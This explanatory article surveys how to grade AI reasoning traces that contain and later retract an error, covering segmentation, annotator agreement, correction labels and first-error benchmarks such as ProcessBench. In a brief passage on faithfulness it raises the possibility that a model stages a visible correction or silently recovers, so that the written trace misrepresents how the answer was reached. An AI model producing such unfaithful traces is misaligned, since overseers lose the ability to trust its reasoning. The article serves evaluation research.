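# How to grade reasoning traces that contain an error and then retract it

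## What a retracted error is and why graders disagree about it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 traces on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning problems, averaging 4,418 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one).

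Graders have to divide a trace into steps before they can grade it, and steps have no standard size. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal et al., 2026) splits traces into sentences and sometimes splits the sentences too, because a single sentence can contain both a result and a plan to check it. He et al. use longer units called sections, each covering one sub-task, and their traces average 16 sections.

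Reasoning models make mistakes in their traces and often retract them. A retraction is a passage that explicitly withdraws something the trace asserted earlier, and a retracted error is a false step that the same trace later withdraws. People disagree about whether a retracted error should count against the trace, and so do automatic graders.

### The pen-price example

A short invented trace shows the pattern. Pens cost $4 for three; what do 18 cost after a 10% discount? The model writes six steps:

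1. 18 pens make 6 groups.
2. 6 × 4 = 28.
3. Ten per cent of 28 is 2.80, so the price is 25.20.
4. Wait, 6 × 4 is 24, not 28.
5. Ten per cent of 24 is 2.40, so the price is 21.60.
6. The answer is $21.60.

Six fours are 24, so step 2 is false, and step 4 retracts it. The final answer is right. Step 3 is harder to describe because its arithmetic is correct for a total of 28, but that total is wrong, and step 4 corrects the total without mentioning the $25.20 that came from it. If the model had left out step 4 and gone straight on to ten per cent of 24, it would have made a silent recovery, reaching the same $21.60 without retracting the error.

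A human annotator can grade a trace like this, but at scale software usually does it. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same score whether or not the trace contains a retracted error. A process reward model is trained to score every step. A judge is a general language model prompted with grading instructions. Process reward models and judges both need some way to handle the retracted error.

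Faithfulness is the extent to which the written trace reflects, or constrains, whatever produces the answer. Studies define it differently.

### Why the problem is recent

Step-by-step grading developed around models that seldom retracted a step. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) explains that models that wrote short traces did not reflect on them, so the steps after a mistake were likely to be wrong too. People who built training data for process reward models could therefore keep an incorrect solution up to its first wrong step and discard the rest without losing much.

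Ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely recovered from their errors in a recent study, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026). Theron had four such models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, solve school and competition mathematics problems and state their confidence after every step. On problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes missed, 231 of the 2,017 traces with an error still ended at the right answer, or about 11%, including any that got there by luck. The models mostly failed to detect their errors, and their average stated confidence at the first false step was between 95% and 99.9%. They could often correct an error if something prompted them to. When Theron overwrote the stated confidence at the false step with 10%, the correction rate was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher than when it was overwritten with 95%.

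Reinforcement learning changed this. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a simple format, but not on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. Such a reward would favour self-correction, because a trace that corrects its own error reaches the right answer more often and is not penalised for having made the error.

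DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Responses also grew longer during training, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at about step 8,200, so the added length may explain part of the rise.

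The words are also an imperfect guide to retraction. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the finished model reasons, found that "wait" and "alternatively" often signal that the model is reconsidering something, but a model can reconsider a step without retracting it. In DeepSeek's best-known example, a model working on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x stops to announce an "aha moment" and starts again. The algebra that DeepSeek printed before that point is correct, and the second attempt begins by squaring both sides, just as the first did. At least in the printed lines, the model goes back over its work without retracting anything false.

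The best evidence that self-correction separates newer models from older ones comes from *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026). A judge labeled 15,282 responses from 15 open models, some trained for reasoning ("thinking" models) and others ordinary instruction-tuned models. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of responses from the thinking models, depending on the benchmark, and in 3–15% of responses from the others. The gap persists in larger models, with rates of 61.3% and 11.3% at 32 billion parameters.

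Reinforcement learning only partly explains self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites work that found self-reflection at epoch 0, before reinforcement learning had acted on the model. Nyandwi and colleagues examined early versions of OLMo-3, an open model family, and found that the thinking branch already corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the instruction-tuned branch. Both versions had been through only supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example texts, so a model can apparently learn self-correction by imitation.

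This habit makes a false step less likely to lead to a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues mapped how the steps depend on one another in 1,260 traces from five models. The reasoning models checked a step mid-solution about 19 times per trace. Of the false steps, 79.6% never fed into the final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. On AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B left 79.7% of its false steps unused, compared with 33.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size. The contrast doesn't hold for every non-reasoning model, since DeepSeek-V3 left 90% unused on the same problems.

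Not all of these harmless errors are retracted. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 of the unused false steps by hand and found that the model had explicitly caught and corrected a third of them. In another 40%, it had just moved on to a different strategy.

### How far graders disagree

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard the marking is for experts. The study used physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and solutions that three frontier models had written as numbered steps. In a pilot, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and only 43% on which step held the first error.

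The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. The team eventually decided to count false claims made along the way as errors, but not the act of abandoning an approach. Someone else could reasonably have chosen a different rule. The choice matters because 24 of the 237 solutions in the main study had a right answer and an error in the reasoning, and in eight of those the error either was in an exploratory branch or was explicitly repaired by the model. Yeadon and colleagues call the self-repaired errors "particularly rubric-dependent".

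Automatic graders differ from one another even more. Yang and colleagues assembled solutions in which mistakes were later corrected and the final answer was right, then tested whether three existing process reward models would accept them as correct. The models accepted 88%, 59% and 27% of the solutions.

### Four questions a grade can answer

Better instructions would remove some of this disagreement, but much of it would remain because graders can use a mark on a trace to answer at least four different questions. He and colleagues separated some of these questions by having annotators record whether a section contained an error, whether it helped towards the right answer, and whether it included a correct reflection. Most graders return only one label or score per step. The two usual conventions are to grade only up to the first error or to grade every step, including those after it. Neither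 convention by itself settles which question a grader is answering.

The strictest standard requires every assertion in the trace to be true. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) includes a prompt asking a judge to rate a trace from 1 to 5 on factuality, with separate ratings for faithfulness, utility and coherence. The top mark for factuality requires all facts and statements to be accurate. Taken literally, this denies the top mark to a trace containing a false statement, even if the model retracts it two lines later. Such strictness is right for some settings, though it can seem pedantic for a homework problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that when a model's trace drives a tool-using agent, one incorrect intermediate step can do damage even if the final answer is correct. In the pen-price example, if the solver had emailed the customer a quotation after step 3, the retraction in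 step 4 would have come too late.

A teacher is more likely to strike out whatever the trace has retracted and ask whether the remaining argument holds. In the pen-price example, that means checking whether steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 support the conclusion. *Measuring AI Reasoning* uses "validity" to mean whether a trace is "a sound line of reasoning", and recommends mechanical checks, such as verifying the arithmetic, wherever possible. A calculator can show that 6 × 4 is not 28, but deciding whether the 28 is still part of the argument requires reading the whole trace. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) uses a related criterion, coherence, which means that earlier steps supply what a step needs, and describes judgments of coherence as subjective.

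A right answer also doesn't show that the amended argument is good. In one solution that Yeadon and colleagues examined, the model correctly concluded that a resonance frequency falls when a player fits a mute to a violin, but its argument was about an amplitude, which happens to fall too.

Someone choosing a model to do their accounts wants to know instead how reliable the model is, and any single trace is only one piece of evidence about that. A retracted error is hard to interpret because it shows both that the model made a mistake and that it caught the mistake. Nyandwi and colleagues make the same point about self-correction in general, and their figures support it. Among text-only models, accuracy was 12.4 percentage points higher in responses with self-correction than in those without it. Among responses where the judge had found some failure in the reasoning, those with self-correction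 reached the right answer at a rate 39 points higher. These are associations, and they vary with the model. In the vision-language models that the team tested at several sizes, the overall advantage shrank from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion.

It also matters whether reflection helps. In the early reasoning models that He and colleagues studied, about 67.8% of reflections did not lead to the right answer. A trace full of "wait" is therefore a weak reason to trust the solver, and one clean trace isn't a strong reason either.

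Finally, a grader may want to know whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its answer. The clearest reason for doubt is silent recovery, where the model gives the correct final answer but leaves the error uncorrected in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the traces of four open models working on school mathematics. The three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family recovered silently in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error openly in less than 6%. The same thing happened on new, unpublished problems, which is evidence against the models having memorised the answers. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, recovered openly in 42.7% of cases.

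So a right answer can follow a wrong trace with no visible repair, and then the trace doesn't show what fixed the mistake. When a repair is visible, it may not be what led to the right answer. In step 4 of the pen-price example, the model appears to catch its mistake, and perhaps it did. But it might have been going to answer 24 whatever the text said, or it might have staged the correction by writing 28 in order to fix it. The six lines would look the same in all three cases.

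## Deciding which steps are errors and which are retractions

Before giving a grade, a grader has to divide the trace into steps, decide which steps assert something false, find the passages that retract an earlier claim, and check whether each retraction worked. Published studies differ on all four tasks, and their choices can change the grade.

### Dividing the trace

*TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping reasoning models early to save money, reviews how researchers divide traces and finds no consensus on what a step is. Researchers usually split a trace at its blank lines, which takes no extra work and leaves the text unchanged. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this partly on the grounds that PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels, also separated steps by line breaks.

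Splitting a trace into paragraphs at blank lines often works well. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted paragraphs by the kind of mental process they contained and found that 82.2% contained only one kind, while about 16% contained two. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead raised the share of single-process units from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the average number of units per trace from 112 to 182. Mixed paragraphs matter for grading because one paragraph can contain both an error and its retraction. If steps 2 to 4 of the pen-price example formed one paragraph, a grader who could give it only one label would have to mark the whole paragraph right or wrong.

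Splitting at blank lines can also make steps too small. Models tend to put blank lines before and after an equation, as *StepWiser* (2025) points out, so the equation and its explanation become separate steps. The split also depends on each model's formatting habits. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) told models to put each step on its own line but split the text at blank lines, so a model that followed the instruction literally produced one long step. Exclusion rates under this rule ranged from 0% to 14% across four models.

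The main alternative is to have a language model re-divide the trace. Yang and colleagues replaced every line break with a space and asked a model to split the text into new steps, merging related steps and keeping distinct reasoning separate. They then trained a model on about 2,000 re-divided examples to write its solutions in such steps from the start.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that a model used this way may divide the same trace differently on a second run and may change the wording as it copies. Changed wording is a serious problem for retracted errors, because a model that tidies the text could remove the error that the grader needs to see. *THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025), a benchmark of how efficiently reasoning models think, guards against this with a prompt that tells the model to insert paragraph breaks and change almost nothing else. Its prompt for scoring steps is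 riskier, because it has the model merge highly repetitive passages into one step and allows at most 35 steps. If a trace does the same sum twice, first wrongly and then correctly, one version could be lost.

Dividing a trace at cue words takes less compute than having a language model do it. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compiled a list of transition words for each model and split the text at those words. On 545 traces from one model, 91.5% of the resulting steps matched a language model's division, and nearly all the rest were too long. However, the list has to be rebuilt for every new model.

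Some researchers prefer longer units. In *REASONINGLENS*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cut traces at words such as "but" and "wait", then have a model group neighbouring pieces into spans that each serve one purpose, such as breaking up the problem or checking a result. The sections that He and colleagues use are broadly similar. Sections make a long trace much easier to read, but they make the position of an error less precise. Steps 1 to 3 of the pen-price example might form one section and steps 4 to 6 another, which moves the first error from the second of six units to the first of two. If the grader treats the whole calculation as one sub-task, the error, the retraction and the right answer all get the same label. For grading retracted errors, units small enough to separate a claim from its retraction are safer, with sections used only for navigation.

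### Trying an approach and asserting something false

Yeadon and colleagues told the models to number their steps and perform one logical operation in each, so annotators didn't have to divide the traces themselves. The annotation rules therefore cover only what counts as an error. Annotators mark the earliest step that asserts something false about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning.

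Under the team's rule on exploration, a solver who applies conservation of energy correctly and then drops the idea has not made an error. Applying it incorrectly is an error, even if the idea doesn't lead to an answer.

Suppose the model in the pen-price example had started by pricing a single pen, written that 4 ÷ 3 is about 1.33, and switched to groups of three because the decimal was awkward. The trace would contain exploration but no error. If the model had written that 4 ÷ 3 is 1.50 before switching, an annotator would mark that step as the first error, even though no later step depends on it.

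A false claim is also still an error if the model later corrects it. In one of the physics solutions, the model claimed that the Choi rank of a quantum channel was 1. Several steps later it calculated the rank correctly and returned to the right bound, but the earlier claim keeps its error label. By the same rule, the first error in the pen-price example is at step 2, even if step 4 corrects it.

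Under the rules, leaving out a derivation is not an error, and neither is making a plausible claim without support. A false remark counts as an error even if it is irrelevant to the question.

Yeadon and colleagues have annotators mark the first mistake in a solution, even when a later one determines the answer. In their example, a solution misreads a height of R as 2R at step 2 and uses 2R consistently from then on, while a separate mistake at step 7 determines the numerical answer. The annotator must mark step 2. Identifying the mistake that caused the result would require a second judgment, which the researchers considered less reliable. The drawback is that the label doesn't show whether the marked error mattered.

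The rules leave some doubt about what counts as asserting a claim, since traces often contain tentative claims such as "maybe the total is 28". Zhang and colleagues' category of state assertion helps here. It covers passages that commit to an assumption or an interim result so that later steps can use it. Along these lines, a grader could treat a claim as asserted if it is stated without hedging or if a later step builds on it. A line reading "6 × 4, is that 28? No, 24" would then count as a trial. Step 2 of the pen-price example would count as an assertion, because it gives the total without hedging and step 3 uses it.

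### How far annotators agree on the location

In the pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, agreement on where the error was rose only from 43% to 64% when neighbouring steps counted as a match. Agreement on whether there was an error at all was 86%.

The main study compared two sets of labels, one from physicists and one from a structured debate between two language models. The two sets agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of the solutions covered by both. Where both sets gave a step for the error, the steps matched 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% expected by chance. Agreement on location was higher than in the pilot, but this isn't good evidence that the final rules helped, because the pilot compared humans with one another and the main study compared humans with AI.

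These figures are a problem for any grade that depends on where the first error is. For example, if the score is the share of steps before the first error, a ten-step solution scores 20% when one annotator puts the error at step 3 and 60% when another puts it at step 7. Training data that stops at the first error has the same uncertainty, and so does any test of whether automatic graders find the exact step. A grader that misses the official step half the time may be doing about as well as a second expert would.

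Counting choices within one step of each other as agreement helps less than it appears to, because some of the extra agreement is due to chance. In a ten-step solution, two people choosing steps at random would pick the same step 10% of the time and land within one step of each other 28% of the time.

Yeadon and colleagues had the lead author settle disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The lead author decided 42 of the 237 solutions this way, including 16 of the 24 that had a right answer and an error in the reasoning. Those 24 include the repaired errors, so the labels that matter most for retracted errors depend heavily on one person's judgment. Raw traces could be even harder to label because they have no numbered steps. It makes sense to report whether there is an error separately from where it is, and to have at least two people mark the location so that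 readers can see how often they agree.

### Finding the retractions

The easiest way to look for retractions is to search for words such as "wait". *From Emergence to Control* (2025) counts an output as self-reflective if it contains any word from a fixed list. In outputs from DeepSeek-R1, "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the detections, which the paper takes as a sign that the word is a reliable indicator. But the figure shows only that "wait" is the word on the list that appears most often, not how often the model was reconsidering anything, let alone retracting it.

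*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) is more careful with its count of phrases that signal a reversal, using it only to compare experimental conditions. "Wait" made up 87% of the matches, and the paper calls the count a surface measure that nobody has yet checked against hand labels.

Models often write "wait" without retracting anything. Li and colleagues show DeepSeek-R1 correctly working out the price of a pencil as 0.29, writing "Wait, that's in dollars" and converting the figure to 29 cents. More generally, *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematical benchmarks and found that what they wrote after their first candidate answer mostly confirmed it.

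Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, measured how well the word "wait" tracks errors. They took correct partial solutions, made copies with one arithmetic error inserted, and had models continue both. After reinforcement learning, one version of OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the cases with an error and in 25.4% of the cases without one. The word is therefore informative, but it produces many false alarms when most steps are correct. If one step in ten were false and these rates held, about three-quarters of the steps followed by "wait" would be correct.

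The rates also changed during training. Before reinforcement learning, the same model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the clean passages. A rise in the count can therefore mean that the model has become more likely to write the word, which makes even the comparison of conditions less reliable.

Counting "wait" can also miss corrections, because some models hardly use the word. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from starting points that lacked it. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still hardly used the word. Those models may have made fewer errors or corrected them in other words, and counting "wait" doesn't show which. Another model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, begins sentences with "but" and "perhaps" where others write "wait". Li and colleagues used similar markers to count changes of direction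 and found an average of 0.28 per response for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.63 for QwQ-plus. Claude was more accurate, at 94.3% against 89.6%.

A judge can read for meaning, but its labels need checking too. Kou and colleagues compared two judges with a panel of experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, mainly because it labeled far too many sentences from the earlier model as revisions. The other judge's labels showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the experts' result. Even this small sample was enough to show that the first judge got the direction of the change wrong.

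Judges also need a definition, and the available definitions of backtracking vary. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) instructs its grader to count backtracking when a trace contains an admission of error, and to exclude comparisons between two valid paths. This is close to retraction, but the count also includes pausing to re-read the problem. Zhang and colleagues define backtracking as giving up on a strategy that can't produce a solution, which needn't involve a false claim. Two studies that report backtracking rates can therefore be counting different things.

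A grader can still use cue words to find candidate passages, but should then write down the earlier claim that each passage withdraws. If there is no such claim, the passage isn't a retraction.

### Checking whether the retraction worked

After finding a retraction, the grader has to compare the original claim, whatever replaces it, and what the later steps use. Small changes to the pen-price example produce four cases.

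In the original trace, the error is withdrawn and fixed, and step 5 uses the corrected total. Step 5 also replaces the $25.20 from step 3 with $21.60, so it is reasonable to treat the $25.20 as withdrawn too.

A model can retract an error without fixing it. Suppose the model writes in step 4 that 6 × 4 is 26, not 28. It has correctly rejected the old total but replaced it with another wrong one, and the answer comes out at $23.40. The repair could also fail later. If step 4 correctly gives 24 but step 5 still takes ten per cent of 28, the model has retracted the wrong total in words but is still using it.

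A retraction can withdraw a correct step. Suppose step 2 correctly gives 6 × 4 as 24 and step 3 reaches $21.60. Step 4 then reads, "Wait, 6 × 4 is 28, not 24", and the final answer is $25.20. The retraction is the first false step, so a grader who took every "wait" as a sign of care would give credit to the step that made the answer wrong.

If step 4 is missing and step 5 uses 24 anyway, the recovery is silent, and the grader has to compare the totals across steps to find it. Searching for cue words won't work, because the only evidence is the changed total.

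### Published labels for corrections

Two published schemes address parts of this problem. *THINK-Bench* classifies reflections, which are passages that question an earlier conclusion or raise a new thought. A valid reflection either accurately identifies an earlier error or offers a new insight that confirms an earlier conclusion. A judge with access to the reference solution sorts invalid reflections into repetition, wrong conclusion, incompleteness (proposing a new analysis without carrying it out) and other errors.

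Li and colleagues report that 92.2% of reflections were valid for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 76.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Valid reflections include confirmations, so a model could score well without correcting a mistake. The prompt also limits the judge to 30 reflections per trace. QwQ-plus averaged 34 markers of a change in direction on difficult questions, so the limit may cut off part of its longest traces.

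Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, developed a finer scheme for factual claims in long answers. They gave the model Gemma-3-12B-IT claims that a grader had flagged as unsupported, and had it choose whether to maintain, correct or retract each one. A judge with web search then labelled the corrections:

- **Fixed:** the correction resolves the error and adds no new one.
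- **New incorrect:** it resolves the original error but introduces another.
- **Failed fix:** it doesn't address the core error, perhaps because it corrects the wrong detail.
- **Retracted:** it acknowledges the error without supplying a correction.
- **Incorrect maintain:** it repeats the original claim.

Outright retractions get separate labels, depending on whether the model was right to withdraw the claim. If the model corrects or retracts a claim that was supported all along, the label is "unstable".

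Withdrawing a claim and fixing it need separate labels because the model was much better at taking back a false claim than at replacing it with a true one. When it chose to retract, it withdrew the right thing 69.4% of the time. Of its attempted corrections, only 14.7% fixed the claim and 72.9% were failed fixes. These rates come from claims that something else had already flagged, so they don't show how often a reasoning model's spontaneous retractions succeed.

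Applied to the pen-price variants, the two schemes would give roughly these labels:

| Variant | Reflection label | Factual-claim label |
|---|---|---|
| 28 withdrawn, 24 supplied | Valid | Fixed |
| 28 withdrawn, 26 supplied | Invalid (wrong conclusion) | Failed fix |
| 24 withdrawn, 28 supplied | Invalid (wrong conclusion) | Unstable |
| 28 replaced by 24 without comment | None | None |

The factual-claim labels distinguish a failed repair from damage to a correct step, but the reflection labels don't. Both schemes miss silent recovery because it leaves no passage to label. The "unstable" label also needs care because Prasad and colleagues assign it automatically, and it would also apply when a true claim is reworded into another true claim.

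The word "retracted" has two meanings even within *Features as Rewards*. In the detailed labels, it describes an attempted correction that only admits the error. In the main results, it describes a successful retraction. How much a retraction repairs also depends on the task. Withdrawing a false date may be all the repair an essay needs, because the essay can still read well without it. But if a calculation withdraws a total, any later step that uses the total, such as taking ten per cent of it, needs a new one. In mathematics, a retraction without a replacement is therefore usually unfinished, and a grader should look for the step that completes it.

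### When the provider shows only a summary

All of this assumes that the grader can read the trace. Some providers show only a summary, which *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) defines as a provider-controlled, non-verbatim abstraction of the reasoning. The paper's tool for checking reasoning step by step can also work on summaries, but in less detail.

A summary of a trace may leave out the error and retraction that the grader needs to see. A summary of the pen-price example might read, "Found the cost of six groups and applied the discount." That would describe the original trace, the silent recovery and a trace with no mistake equally well. Even if the summary mentioned that the model corrected an arithmetic slip, the grader couldn't check what the slip was or whether later steps relied on it. The summary might also contain an error that wasn't in the reasoning.

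Sometimes there isn't even a summary of the reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 human rights cases under three prompt settings. The summaries were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although the models averaged 1,700 to 3,500 hidden reasoning tokens. The study graded only the visible legal assessment because the summaries gave it nothing reliable to score.

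Summaries may also do little to help people solve the problem. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten reasoning problems in the style of a law school admission test, with either an AI's answer alone, its full trace or a summary. Those who saw a summary performed about as well as those who saw only the answer.

A written solution can also leave out errors the model made earlier. Yeadon and colleagues marked numbered solutions that the models wrote on request, which may be tidier than the reasoning that came before them. A grader working from a summary or a finished solution can mark the errors in it, but can't conclude from an error-free one that the model made no mistakes while reasoning.

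## Grading only to the first error

First-error grading marks a trace by the position of its first false step, so the mark for the pen-price example is step 2, regardless of the later steps. Some widely used training data and tests for process reward models follow this convention.

### PRM800K

Uesato and colleagues introduced an early version in 2022. They defined a significant error as a step that is incorrect or that makes the correct solution impossible to reach unless the solver revises that step. *AutoPRM* (2024) adopted this definition for its training data. Annotators looked for the first significant error in each solution. All steps before it counted as correct and all steps after it as incorrect.

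*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, released PRM800K, a dataset that much later work builds on. It contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and human annotators marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Everything else is negative, so a true statement can be labelled negative if it is unreasonable in context or too hard to check.

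In the first of two annotation phases, which supplied about 5% of the labels, annotators rated several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from one they had approved. In the second, they rated complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Neither phase tested whether a solution recovered after a false step. Recoveries would have been rare anyway, because the researchers mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers for the second phase, and only 13.2% of that phase's solutions reached the correct answer.

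Lightman and colleagues deliberately stopped at the first error for two reasons. First, they wanted a fair comparison between labelling steps and labelling only final answers. Both methods show whether a solution contains a mistake, and step labels that stop at the first mistake add only its location. Labels on later steps would have given the step-labelling method a further advantage. Second, they wanted the two kinds of label to take similar effort. They argue that this is the case when the final answer is hard to check, because deciding whether a solution is correct then amounts to finding its first mistake. This holds only if every solution containing a mistake is incorrect, which isn't true of a trace that retracts the mistake and gets the right answer.

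"Let's Verify Step by Step" makes the same assumption when it combines step scores into a score for the whole solution. Its process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of those probabilities. If such a model gives 0.05 to step 2 of the pen-price example and 0.95 to each of the other five steps, the solution scores 0.05 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.039. If the trace had instead stopped after step 3 and answered $25.20, the same step scores would give it 0.05 × 0.95², or about 0.045. The trace with the wrong answer scores slightly higher because it has fewer step scores to multiply. Taking the minimum of the step scores, which the paper also tests, gives both traces 0.05. Under either rule, nothing the trace does after step 2 can raise its score.

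These scores worked well on the solutions they were built for. Lightman and colleagues used their best model to pick one solution from a large pool for each test problem, and its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers.

### ProcessBench and its score

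*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of first-error grading. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four mathematics sets, ranging from primary-school sums to olympiad questions. A grader has to name the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. The benchmark counts steps from zero and uses −1 for a solution with no wrong step, so the label for the pen-price example would be 1.

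At least three experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked each solution, with access to the reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the team discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions overall. Errors were hard to locate even in the solutions they kept. On the hardest of the four sets, the first three experts all agreed on 80.1% of the error-free solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. The benchmark therefore over-represents errors that experts can agree on, so grading its solutions may be easier than grading ordinary ones.

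The score, which the benchmark calls F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names exactly the right step, and *b* is the share of clean solutions that it passes as clean.

Of the 1,000 solutions to MATH problems, 594 are flawed and 406 are clean. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, an early open process reward model, found the first error in 18.0% of the flawed solutions and passed 82.0% of the clean ones. Its score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, 2 × 18.0 × 82.0 / (18.0 + 82.0), or 29.5. A grader that passed every solution would have the same ordinary average as this model, 50, but a harmonic mean of zero.

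Researchers still use the benchmark and its score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes the usual way to locate the first error with a model that outputs a probability for each step. The first step with a probability below 0.5 is the predicted error, and if there is no such step, the solution counts as valid. Later steps don't change the prediction, even if the probability goes back up.

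A grader can score lower on a benchmark by using a stricter definition of an error than the benchmark does. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a verifier with the help of the proof checker Lean, labels the first unjustified step as the error, even if the step is true. Over three successive checkpoints of one training run, the number of solutions in which the verifier flagged an error too early, by ProcessBench's labels, rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* conjectures that this difference in labelling explains most of the verifier's shortfall on the benchmark, but hasn't tested this.

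ProcessBench's more serious limitation for retracted errors is its choice of solutions. Twelve instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, which average five to nine steps, and models of this kind seldom correct themselves. Even so, 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers contain errors, with rates of 3.5% on the easiest problems and 51.8% on the hardest. The labels don't show how many of those errors were repaired, how many cancelled out and how many never mattered. A good score on ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence that a grader can handle a long trace with many retractions.

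### Prefix labels

To formalize this convention, Jia and colleagues write a trace as a question followed by steps 1 to *T*, and define a prefix as the question plus the first *t* steps. They label each prefix instead of each step, because steps after an error inherit it, which makes it unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct on its own. A retraction therefore can't improve the grade, because any prefix that includes it also includes the error.

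Let *c*(*t*) be 1 if the first *t* steps contain no error and 0 if they contain at least one. (Jia and colleagues use the opposite coding, with 1 for an error.) Two properties follow directly:

- *c*(*t* + 1) ≤ *c*(*t*). Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the labels can fall from 1 to 0 but can't rise again. This is called monotonicity.
- *c*(*T*) = min{*c*(1), …, *c*(*T*)}. The whole trace is clean only if every prefix is clean, so a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest link.

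The prefix labels for the pen-price example are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The fourth label is 0 even though step 4 is true, because it covers the first four steps together, which still include the claim that 6 × 4 is 28.

A trace's prefix labels contain no more information than the position of its first error. A six-step trace has only seven possible label sequences, one for each position of the first error and one for a trace with no errors. Marking each step right or wrong separately would allow 64. The pen-price example gets the same six labels as a trace that makes the same mistake at step 2, never retracts it and takes four more steps to reach $25.20.

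It is easy to confuse labelling prefixes with labelling steps. Lightman and colleagues have no labels after the first error, so their model gets no training signal for later steps. *AutoPRM* labels every later step incorrect. If the training data includes repaired traces, this teaches the model that a valid correction is a bad step. *VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for several subjects, instead allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake.

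Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define the first error differently, as the first step after which the reasoning can no longer yield the right answer. A trace that ends with the right answer has no such step, so its labels are all 1. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) reaches the same result from two axioms: if every step is correct, the answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the answer is wrong. The pen-price example has the right answer, so by the second axiom none of its steps is incorrect, including "6 × 4 = 28".

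These labels are also monotonic, but they mark a point of no return, whereas ProcessBench marks a false claim. The two definitions nearly coincide for a model that never recovers from its mistakes. They lead to opposite grades on a repaired trace, so it matters which one a study used.

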